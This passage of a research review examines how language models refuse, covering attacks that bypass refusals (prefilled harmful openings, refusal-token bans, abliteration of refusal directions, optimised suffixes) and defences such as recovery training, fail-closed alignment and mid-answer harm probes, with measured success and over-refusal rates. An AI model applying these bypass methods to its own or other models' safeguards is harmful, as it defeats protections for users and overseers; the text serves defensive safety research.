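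That timing fits what Struppek and colleagues saw when they supplied the start of the reasoning for several models, including Qwen3, which often wrote harmful content in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. But a low score for refusal words during reasoning does not prove that the model has not yet decided whether to refuse. The measure would miss a decision expressed as a statement that the request breaks the rules if the model was not also about to write "I cannot".

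One set of activations may not be enough to explain why a reasoning model refuses, because the text the model has already written can preserve the decision to refuse, and changing that text can reverse it.

### When recognition and refusal come apart

Safety training seems to strengthen a model's tendency to refuse more than its ability to recognise harm. Weng and colleagues found that probes could already identify harmful requests in base models, and that alignment did not consistently improve the probes' performance. But the MLP contribution to refusal words grew in all 18 pairs of models.

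Reblitz-Richardson found a similar difference in OLMo-3, whose developer released copies from many stages of its training. The patterns that distinguish moral from neutral text formed before any safety training and mostly remained afterward. The direction that controlled refusal in the finished model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the closest equivalent in the base model. Unrelated directions would usually have a lower similarity, so the base model had a weak precursor. But safety training built most of the refusal direction.

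Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, after the template had marked the end of the user's turn, the activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse them. At this second position, the activations for harmful requests that the model was about to answer resembled those for harmless requests it answered.

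To test whether the difference was causal, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the user's request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No", and the correct answer for a harmless request was "No". Pushing the activations for harmless requests along the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Only the change along the harm direction seems to have altered the model's judgement of the request.

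The second half of that test is weaker than the first, because a direction that merely favours negative words would also leave the answer at "No". In a discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the difference needed more study and said the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making the model produce refusal tokens.

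The first half has only partly held up. Reblitz-Richardson used the harm direction to reverse 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction reversed 23% in an initial test but none in a stricter test with a random control.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, argue that recognising harm and refusing depend on separate directions. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found that the two directions were strongly opposed in the early layers but nearly unrelated in the later ones.

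A model can also refuse a request that its activations do not mark as harmful. In Kwon's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless requests, even though the dangerous-sounding questions had an average harm score of only 0.23. Something about the wording led to refusal without a strong harm reading, much as single words did in the models that Kim and Kim trained.

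Some jailbreaks appear to work because a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. *HARC* (2026) describes one that weakened the refusal signal while the model processed the request but left the harm signal intact. Both signals were strong during the harmful answer, and the researchers conclude that the refusal signal had returned too late to change it. Kwon's experiments suggest caution about this interpretation, because the harm signal at the start of an answer changed with whatever words Kwon put there, even when they were unrelated to the request. A strong signal partway through a harmful answer may partly reflect the harmful text that the model has just written.

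It is still unclear whether the refusal direction represents a general tendency to decline or only a tendency to use certain words. To help settle this, an experimenter could strengthen the direction on harmless requests while banning the model's stock refusal phrases. If the model still declined using different words, the direction would represent more than a preference for those phrases. If it answered normally or produced scattered negative words, that would suggest the direction mainly affects word choice.

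## Training models to refuse partway through an answer

If shallow alignment is why models comply after a prefill, safety training that covers more of the answer should make them comply less often. Retraining a model this way therefore tests the explanation as well as defending the model. The results need careful interpretation, because a model can become better at resisting the attack it was trained against without becoming better at resisting others.

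### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024, using what they call safety recovery examples. Each example combines a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. The refusal starts wherever the harmful text stops, often mid-sentence. Ordinary safety training data contains almost no text like this.

The training minimises

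$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term covers only the refusal tokens. The harmful tokens serve as context, so the model does not learn to write them. The second term uses ordinary instructions *x′* with answers *y′* written by the original model, which discourages the model being trained from changing its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers set α to 0.2.

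The training used 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the tests. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy that no longer refused wrote the harmful answers. In half of the draws *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. Each non-zero value of *k* came up only about 13 times over ten passes through the data, so the model had to learn something more general than what to do at one position.

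The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. The suffixes are strings that an automated search adds to a request to make the model more likely to start by agreeing. In the sampling test, the researchers tried many sampling settings and kept the most harmful answer.

| Test | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
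| 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, main benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, main benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The theory of shallow alignment predicts both these results and the higher divergence at later positions. The model lost little general usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

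The prefilling test closely matched the training, because both used the start of a harmful answer and the longest prefill was well within the 100-token training range. Much longer prefills, which weakened even Claude Sonnet 4's refusals, are a harder test. The suffix search ran against the retrained model but still optimised for an agreeable opening. Someone who knew about the defence would look for a suffix that also prevents the later refusal, so 19.0% may understate the risk.

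The comparison with the original model also does not show how much of the improvement came from extra refusal training of any kind. Lyu and colleagues provide a better comparison, in which models with standard safety training remained highly vulnerable to prefilling, while training on recovery examples sharply reduced its success. But the recovery examples helped much less when harmful text appeared at random positions. Training against such insertions worked best on that test and was still competitive on prefilling. Recovery examples therefore seem to teach a model to turn back from a harmful beginning more than to reject harmful text wherever it occurs.

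### Protecting the opening during later training

To test whether changes to the opening tokens caused Llama-2-7B-Chat's rapid loss of refusals, Qi and colleagues repeated the harmful training with a new objective that limits how far the early probabilities can move. It multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position *t* by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

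Before training starts, the two models are identical and the weight is 1. As training makes a token more probable than it was in the aligned model, the weight falls, and it falls faster when β is large. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable as before, its weight is 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 for the rest. The model can therefore keep learning the body of an answer but barely change how the answer begins.

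After ordinary training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests. With the new objective, the rate was 4.6%. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 81.6% with ordinary training and 1.9% with the new objective.

Variations on the method show why the early positions matter. When the constraint was weak at every position, 86.2% of answers were harmful. Making it strong at every position reduced this to 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn useful tasks. Its accuracy after training on school mathematics was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training and 37.4% when the constraint was strong only at the start. The method also needed a gradual start to training, without which 29.1% of answers were harmful.

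This is good evidence that changes to the first five tokens cause most of the collapse. It does not show that the model stayed safe further into its answers. The model could still learn from the harmful examples at later tokens, and the tests used ordinary requests, so it might have become more willing to continue a harmful beginning. As a defence, the objective suits companies that let customers train a model on the company's servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary objective instead.

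Recovery examples gave weaker protection here. The model retrained on them still gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests after training on the same 100 harmful examples. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, it gave harmful answers to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model.

### Penalising what the base model still prefers

Bach and colleagues wanted to complete the change that safety training had begun, without adding refusals partway through harmful answers. They adjusted the logits during text generation and also built a similar correction into the model's weights.

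For each position in 330 harmful answers, the method selects the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed those in the aligned model. Training then penalises the square of the aligned model's logits for these tokens. This pulls each logit towards zero, lowering positive logits but raising negative ones. To preserve general ability, the model also learns to imitate a mixture of the aligned and base models on mathematics problems.

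The tests used different harmful requests, and each prefill supplied a full sentence agreeing to the request.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2, recovery examples did almost as well, with 0.8% harmful answers. The two methods were also close against optimised suffixes, at 0.4% and 1.6%, given how much the results varied between runs. However, they were compared only on Llama-2, the easiest of the four models to protect. Qwen2.5 still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the requests after retraining, so success on Llama-2 does not reliably predict success on newer models.

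Bach and colleagues also suggest that their method makes a model reason more about safety. The stronger evidence for this is that the share of Qwen3's replies to 384 prefilled requests that included reasoning about safety rose from 37.8% to 60.2%. The number of replies that were safe and included explicit reasoning about safety also rose, from 9 to 196, but this is weaker evidence because the number of safe replies of any kind rose from 15 to 321. The share of safe replies with such reasoning therefore hardly changed, from 60% to 61%.

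Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, a format that can suppress refusals, so they would probably not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. The researchers did not test a token ban.

### Safe answers without refusal words

A ban on refusal words that lasts the whole answer could also stop a model from refusing partway through. Rachidy and colleagues therefore introduced Strategic Deflection in July 2025, which trains models to give a safe answer that needs no refusal words.

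GPT-4o turned each of 100 harmful requests into a harmless question on the same topic. A request about stealing from a museum, for example, became a question about how museums protect their collections. Another model then wrote one answer to the harmless question and one to the harmful request, both starting with the same agreeable phrase. Repeating this with 34 such phrases produced 3,400 pairs of answers.

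The training teaches the model to prefer the safe answer. If *o* is the shared opening, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the safe and harmful text that follows, the preference depends on

$$\log\pi(o,a^+\mid x)-\log\pi(o,a^-\mid x)=\log\pi(a^+\mid x,o)-\log\pi(a^-\mid x,o)$$

The probability of the opening cancels out, so the model can satisfy this part of the objective only by changing what it writes after the opening. A second part trains the model to imitate the whole safe answer, including its agreeable opening.

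The researchers tested the defence on 520 harmful requests. They started each answer with an agreeable opening and penalised refusal-related words throughout. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Original | Strategic Deflection | Recovery examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.6% | 34.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.3% | 8.5% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | 13.1% | not tested |

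The 59.4% rate of harmful answers after training on recovery examples is far above the 2.8 to 4.5% that Qi and colleagues measured with prefilling alone. The two tests used different requests, openings and judges, but the size of the gap suggests that the model's recoveries depended heavily on refusal words. Recovery training still cut harmful answers by about a third, so the recoveries did not depend entirely on those words.

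Strategic Deflection did better, which makes it the most direct evidence that training can reduce a model's dependence on refusal words. The size of the improvement is less certain. The penalty covered many ordinary words as well as stock refusals, and the printed answers contain misspellings and broken phrases. The judge counted any answer without harmful content as safe, even if it was useless. But damage to the text cannot explain the whole improvement, because the original models wrote many harmful answers under the same penalty.

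The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same pairs with DPO, a widely used alternative, 72.6% of its answers under the attack were still harmful. DPO compares the model with a copy of it from before the training and lacks the imitation term, and either difference could explain the result. Training with the successful method took just over three hours on one graphics processor.

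After this training, the models still mostly refused openly when they were not under attack. The share of replies with refusal phrases fell from 99.6% to 98.0% in Llama-2 and from 95.8% to 85.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. Training on answers that open agreeably may have caused the larger drop, though none of Llama-3.2-3B's replies to direct requests were harmful.

Rachidy and colleagues did not test a token ban by itself or a prefill containing the start of a harmful answer. The opening they supplied closely resembled those in the training data, and someone who knew about the defence could choose a different opening. They measured general ability on four sets of 100 questions and found little change, but they did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous. This omission is important because a deflecting model appears to help while answering a different question, so a user with a legitimate question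 might not notice.

### Several internal routes to refusal

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* targets a model's internal states. In engineering, a fail-closed system blocks access if one of its parts breaks. The researchers argue that current models do the opposite, because removing one refusal direction is often enough to make them comply.

Their training runs in rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed directions, the activations *h* become

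$$h'=h-QQ^\top h$$

Suppose *h* is (3, 4, 1) and the first two directions lie along the first two axes. Removing the first direction leaves (0, 4, 1), and removing the second leaves (0, 0, 1), so any refusal the model then learns has to use the third component.

After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, the researchers removed only the newest direction during each round, and the rate rose to 97% when they later removed all ten. The full method had therefore given the model other ways to refuse. But when the researchers searched the finished model for a new refusal direction and removed it, 17% of the model's answers were harmful.

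Average prefilling success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of prefilled requests, even though it was the most resistant of the five models to jailbreak prompts, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Evidently, a model with several internal routes to refusal may not use any of them once an answer has begun agreeably. The training taught refusal from the first token of the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that some models may also need explicit training on prefills.

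The study also measured the drawbacks of recovery examples more thoroughly than Qi and colleagues had. The next table shows the percentage of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model answered, and the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Model | Harmless answered: original | Harmless answered: recovery | Harmless answered: fail-closed | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: recovery | Jailbreaks: fail-closed |
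|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 30% | 46% | 14.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 26% | 92% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 40% | 88% | 40.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 76% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 98% | 96% | 28.5% | 9.0% | 1.1% |

Recovery examples made three of the models refuse most of the harmless questions. They also lowered the average conversation-quality score from 6.6 to 4.9 out of 10, while the fail-closed models averaged 6.3. This loss of usefulness was larger than the one in the 2024 experiment, which was small. Recovery examples did not worsen Gemma-2-9B's handling of harmless questions, but they also gave it little protection.

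The comparison somewhat favours the fail-closed method because its training included 200 harmless questions from the same collection as the 50 test questions. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for phrases.

Recovery training failed against one jailbreak that scrambles the request, which succeeded 82% of the time on Gemma-2-9B both before and after the training. The researchers found that the jailbreak almost entirely suppressed activity along the retrained model's refusal direction. Restoring that activity stopped the jailbreak from working, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it succeeding 80% of the time. The model had learned from recovery examples but still relied on a single direction.

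Three of the six attacks ran a new search against each retrained model, which is a stronger test than reusing old jailbreaks, but none of the searches specifically targeted the new refusal mechanisms. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. The researchers did not test token bans or models that reason before answering.

### Rewarding safe content

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards for GPT-5. Older training taught a model to decide whether to refuse based mainly on the request. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about fireworks. It fully answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and gave a stock refusal to the one that sounded more suspicious.

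The new method judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives reasons and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each final answer for safety *s* and helpfulness *h*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards their product:

$$r=h\times s$$

A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe one-line refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2 gets a reward of only 0.2, while a general answer with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.7 gets 0.7, so a fixed refusal phrase is no longer the easiest way to get a high reward.

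Young's argument about where harm is decided, if it is right, is also a reason to extend safety training further into the answer. Two answers to a question about a dangerous chemical could begin with the same general explanation and differ only in whether they later give exact quantities. Harm then depends on those later tokens, so they should receive a training signal.

Yuan and colleagues tested this approach on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. The new training made answers safer when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and left them about as safe when the purpose was plainly malicious. It also made safe answers more helpful, so it seems to reduce needless refusals.

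These comparisons used ordinary requests, so they don't show how the models would behave under a token ban or a prefill. The printed example from GPT-5 still opens with an apology and a statement that it can't help, then offers safer assistance. The model had already reached the decision to refuse during its reasoning, before a ban on refusal words in the final answer would take effect. It would also have practice in giving other kinds of safe answers, so it might handle the ban better than an older model, but that prediction needs testing.

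### Longer and more varied refusals

Other developers have also moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), which reviews earlier work. The newer refusals vary more in wording, and two studies suggest that this changes how a model represents refusal internally.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from how training changes activations at the first token. Each vocabulary token has its own vector, and training on a refusal pushes the activations towards the vector of the refusal's first token. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes in the same direction. Labunets measures how concentrated these targets are with a quantity called stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the signal. If *f<sub>k</sub>* is the share of refusals that begin with token *k*,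 the stable rank of the targets is

$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

The stable rank is 1.04 when 96% of refusals share a first token, and 15 when fifteen first tokens are equally common. Varying the later words does not change it.

In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the training signal and the resulting activations. They also made refusal harder to disable by removing a single direction. A lack of variety in openings could explain why so many models have one dominant refusal direction, although the evidence comes from one very small model.

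*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports a similar effect from longer refusals. Abliteration means removing the refusal direction from a model's weights. The researchers had GPT-4o write long, structured refusals to 4,289 harmful requests and trained three small models on them. After abliteration, these models still refused 90.9 to 96.7% of the time. The new refusals were both longer and more structured than ordinary ones, so the result does not show which of these differences mattered.

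Varied wording also reduced mistaken refusals in the models that Kim and Kim trained. None of these three experiments used a token ban, but variety should help against one. Suppose two models each begin 98% of their answers to harmful requests with a refusal and 2% with an agreement. The first model begins 96% of its answers with "I" and 2% with other refusal openings. If an experimenter bans "I", this model will agree half the time. The second model divides its refusals equally among ten openings, so banning the most common one raises agreement only from 2% to 2.2%. Banning all ten would leave only agreement, unless the model had also learned safe answers that need no refusal words. Supplying an agreeable opening would bypass both models' refusal openings without a ban.

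## Checking for harm while the answer is being written

A company that hosts a model controls the software that picks each token, so it can check an answer as the model writes it and stop the model partway. Some of these checks need no change to the model's weights. They can act at any point in the answer, whereas the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues covered only the first 100 tokens.

### Reinserting the start of the assistant's turn

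The chat template marks the beginning of the model's answer with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. Refusals in safety training usually come directly after this header. *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) describes a defence that reinserts the header partway through an answer, which puts the model back in the position where it learned to refuse.

The defence has two versions. In the first, the software copies the text so far at regular intervals, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and shows the user the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. The second version uses a linear probe on the activations at one of the header tokens instead of generating extra text. The software stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful.

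The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful answers, taking a reading every 25 tokens up to the 500th. It was more than 99.5% accurate on answers kept out of training, across several model families. Probes that read the last token of the answer did worse. Inserting a line break instead of the header gave a much weaker signal, so the interruption alone does not explain the result.

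### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

To get long harmful texts, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four benchmarks. They then supplied the beginnings of its answers to other models. On one benchmark, 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time.

Training on recovery examples helped when the supplied text was short but failed as it grew, with refusals down to about 40% at 500 tokens. The probe stopped nearly 100% of the harmful answers at every length up to 2,500 tokens. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column shows the range across the four benchmarks with 500 tokens supplied, and the last column covers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

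| Defence | Harmful answers refused or stopped | Harmless questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Separate guard model (Granite Guardian) | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Header reinserted, model replies | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header reinserted, probe reads it | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

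The rows use two different measures. For the first two, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, which would miss a later or unusually worded refusal. For the others, they counted how often the check raised an alarm. The last column seems to leave out questions that the model itself refused when a check was running, which would explain why the probe's figure is lower than the undefended model's.

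### Why the harm signal outlasts the refusal

With 500 tokens supplied, Gemma-2-9B almost never refused, yet the probe classified nearly all of the answers as harmful from the model's activations. The model therefore had information about the harm but wasn't using it to refuse. Kwon's probe had shown the same for the request, but this probe's reading is taken at the header, after the harmful text, so it also reflects the content of the answer. The model may have detected the harm again from that text instead of retaining the information from the request.

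The probes might also have learned to recognise one model's style rather than harmful content, because the harmful answers in their training data and the prefills in the test came from a fine-tuned GPT model. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) repeated the 500-token test with harmful text from a different model. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 82 to 91% of the time, depending on the benchmark. With the published probes, the rate was at most 2.5%, so the probes are unlikely to be relying on style alone.

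The version without a probe adds causal evidence, because inserting the header often made the model refuse even though the header contains nothing about harm. The model could still use what it had read once it had a new place to begin an answer, which fits the idea that safety training tied refusal to the start of an answer. In Claude Sonnet 4, a close substitute for the header brought refusals back to at least 90% at every length tested. Inserting a header worked less well on a DeepSeek distillation, where the probe still stopped nearly everything. The probe could easily read information about harm in that model, but the information was less likely to produce a refusal.

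The researchers also tracked a set of internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2. These were almost inactive during a harmful answer and became active at the reinserted header. This was a single example, and the tool they used to find the features had been trained on the base model.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the activations between the request and the harmful answer pointed towards refusal words such as "sorry" and towards harm words such as "illegal". Both signals weakened as the supplied text went on, but only the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests.

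Their defence records both signals just before the supplied text and strengthens the refusal signal whenever it drops too low. On one benchmark with 500 supplied tokens, this cut harmful answers from 90.4% to 0.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas pushing the activations in random directions only cut them to 80.5%. In a small Gemma 4 model, however, random directions worked just as well, with 0.3% harmful answers, so the effect there could come from disturbing the model in any way, as in one of Kwon's experiments.

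The signal also appears in the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, pause generation at a random fifth of the tokens and use a lightly retrained copy of the model to measure how likely it is to call its own text illegal and unethical. With this check, the share of attempts that failed across seven kinds of jailbreak rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. The check worked best immediately after the harmful content appeared and much less well later, whereas the header readings became clearer as the answer grew, so how long the signal seems to last depends partly on how researchers measure it.

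### False alarms and computing time

The more often a check runs, the more chances it has to be wrong. With one check every 25 tokens, a 500-token answer gets 20 checks. If each had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the software would interrupt 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or 9.5%, of harmless answers. Errors within one answer probably tend to occur together, which would lower that figure, but the accuracy of a single check still overstates the reliability of the whole system.

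Yang and colleagues found far more refusals of harmless questions than *Any-Depth Alignment* had reported, according to one of their two judges. The table gives the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each judge counted as refused, with and without the probe.

| Model | WildGuard: no probe | WildGuard: probe | DeepSeek: no probe | DeepSeek: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
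| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 21.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 60.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 4.8% |

The judges may disagree about answers that the probe cut off. WildGuard, a safety classifier, could count these as refusals, while the DeepSeek judge was instructed to accept any genuine attempt to help. Mathematics scores suggest that the probe did interrupt some answers. With the probe running, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition problems fell from 92% to 80%, and Gemma 4's on school problems fell from 94% to 85%.

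Yang and colleagues had to train new probes for both of those models themselves, using the original code. With the published probes, mathematics scores fell by at most three points. The probe may therefore need careful adjustment for each new model. Yang and colleagues were also testing a competing defence, which raised refusals on the same questions by 4 points or less, as measured by WildGuard.

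Each probe reading takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly as long as generating one token, because the software reuses the computation it has already stored. One reading every 25 tokens therefore adds about 4% to the work. A separate guard model that rereads a 10,000-token answer takes nearly 500 milliseconds per check. The version that lets the model reply would add more work than the probe, up to 20% if the model writes 20 extra tokens after every 100, although the software can generate these in parallel with the main answer. In both versions, the user may see some harmful text before the check stops it.

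### Forcing the model's own refusal opening

D-STT, short for "decoding safety trigger tokens", uses forced decoding as a defence and intervenes only at the first token. In *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collect 72 refusals from a model and count their first tokens. D-STT then draws the first token of every answer from those counts, whether or not the request is harmful, and lets the model continue normally.

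The method forces Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin its answer with the token "I". After a harmful request, the model tends to continue with "cannot". When asked how to wrap a present, it wrote "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. The method assumes that the first token largely determines whether the model refuses, and that a harmless answer can begin with the same token. The second assumption fails when the forced opening is longer. Forcing one token lowered Llama-2's score for the quality of ordinary answers by about 1.5%, but forcing two lowered it by 11% and forcing four by 23.5%.

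Gu and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B against a kind of jailbreak in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 88% of the time. Forcing the answer to begin with "Hi", a neutral control, reduced this to 46%, and forcing a refusal token reduced it to 6%. Removing the agreeable opening therefore accounted for about half of the improvement, and the refusal token for the rest. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which favours a method that forces stock openings, but GPT-4's harm ratings ranked the three conditions in the same order.

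The benefit was smaller on newer models. Against the same kind of jailbreak, failures to refuse fell from 78% to 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 48% to 32% in Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 12% to 16% in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points in four of the five models and from 12.0% to 20.8% in Gemma-2-9B. The method added 2% to response time on Llama-2 and 6% on Vicuna.

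Gu and colleagues acknowledge that D-STT relies on shallow alignment and that an attack acting later in the answer could get around it. They tested an instruction to avoid the words that usually come second in a refusal. Vicuna failed to refuse 32% of these requests without the defence and none with it. A token ban on the same words would be a harder test, because the model could not ignore it. D-STT also has no natural place to act when someone has supplied the opening of the answer, since the first token is already there.

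### Sorting requests by risk

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences. A classifier attached to the model's last layer first sorts each input as harmful, harmless or uncertain. Harmful inputs get a fixed refusal. Inputs that seem harmless go to a "twin", a copy of the model trained on recovery examples. Uncertain inputs go to both the original model and the twin, and the software compares their probabilities for the first two tokens.

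The researchers call this comparison "thinking", although neither model writes any reasoning. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 90% and "I" 10%, while the twin gives them 5% and 95%. The similarity is 0.16, below the threshold of 0.2, so the twin chooses the token. If the original gave "Sure" 70% and "I" 30%, the similarity would be 0.44. The software would then mix the two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 80% on the twin's, and "I" would get 82%.

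This part extends *SafeDecoding* (2024), which raises the probability of safe text and lowers that of harmful text. Like D-STT, SafeDecoding assumes that correcting the first tokens is enough. That assumption fails under a prefill. In Fang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, SafeDecoding still allowed harmful answers to more than 80% of requests with a 20-token prefill. SafeThinker did much better, and tests with parts of it removed show why. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

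| Version | 10 tokens supplied | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Full SafeThinker | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Twin answers everything | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Original model answers inputs that look harmless | 38.0% | 43.3% | 42.4% |
| Original model answers uncertain inputs | 35.8% | 43.6% | 41.2% |

The twin alone resisted prefills better than the full system, so most of this protection comes from retraining and not from checks during generation. The rest of the system helped more against jailbreak prompts. One kind, which wraps the request in nested fiction, succeeded 6.6% of the time against the twin alone and never against the full system. All the prefills were shorter than the 100 tokens covered in the twin's training, so these results do not show how SafeThinker would handle a 500-token prefill.

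Fang and colleagues report response times close to those of the undefended model, although the system needs extra memory for the twin. Llama-3's conversation score fell from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10, and its mathematics score hardly changed. The researchers did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the *Fail-Closed Alignment* comparison, recovery examples made Llama-3-8B refuse most such questions, which suggests that they should have been tested here too.

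### Reading only the request

SafeThinker's classifier reads the supplied opening along with the request, and it classified many prefilled inputs as harmless or uncertain. A monitor that reads only the request, as Kwon's probe did, avoids this problem because a supplied opening cannot change the activations on the request. The defence by Yang and colleagues also takes its reading before the supplied text, and it switches on only if the request seems risky.

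The version of refusal-gated decoding that reads activations showed that such a monitor also adds very little time, because it needs only one reading per request.

Someone can still mislead the monitor by rewording the request. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a defence that screens requests and adds a safety report to those it lets through. The paper lists role-play, disguised meaning and long distracting passages as ways to hide harmful intent. Yang and colleagues tested their defence only with plainly harmful requests, so their results do not show how well it would work against these methods.

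*Any-Depth Alignment* provides some evidence that harm is easier to detect once the model has begun its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the request and separated as the answer grew. However, this result comes from a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences. Kwon's probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests well when they were plainly worded, so the overlap may apply mainly to disguised or ambiguous requests.

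When a request is disguised, harm is often easier to detect in the answer than in the request. Against four kinds of jailbreak prompt, Gemma-2-9B's average rate of harmful answers was 76.5% without a defence, 62.5% after training on recovery examples and 2.0% with the header probe. The model wrote these answers itself, so the probe's success did not depend on supplied text. A service could run both kinds of monitor, checking the request to catch openly harmful requests used with a prefill, and the answer to catch harm that results from disguised requests.

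### Who can switch the checks off

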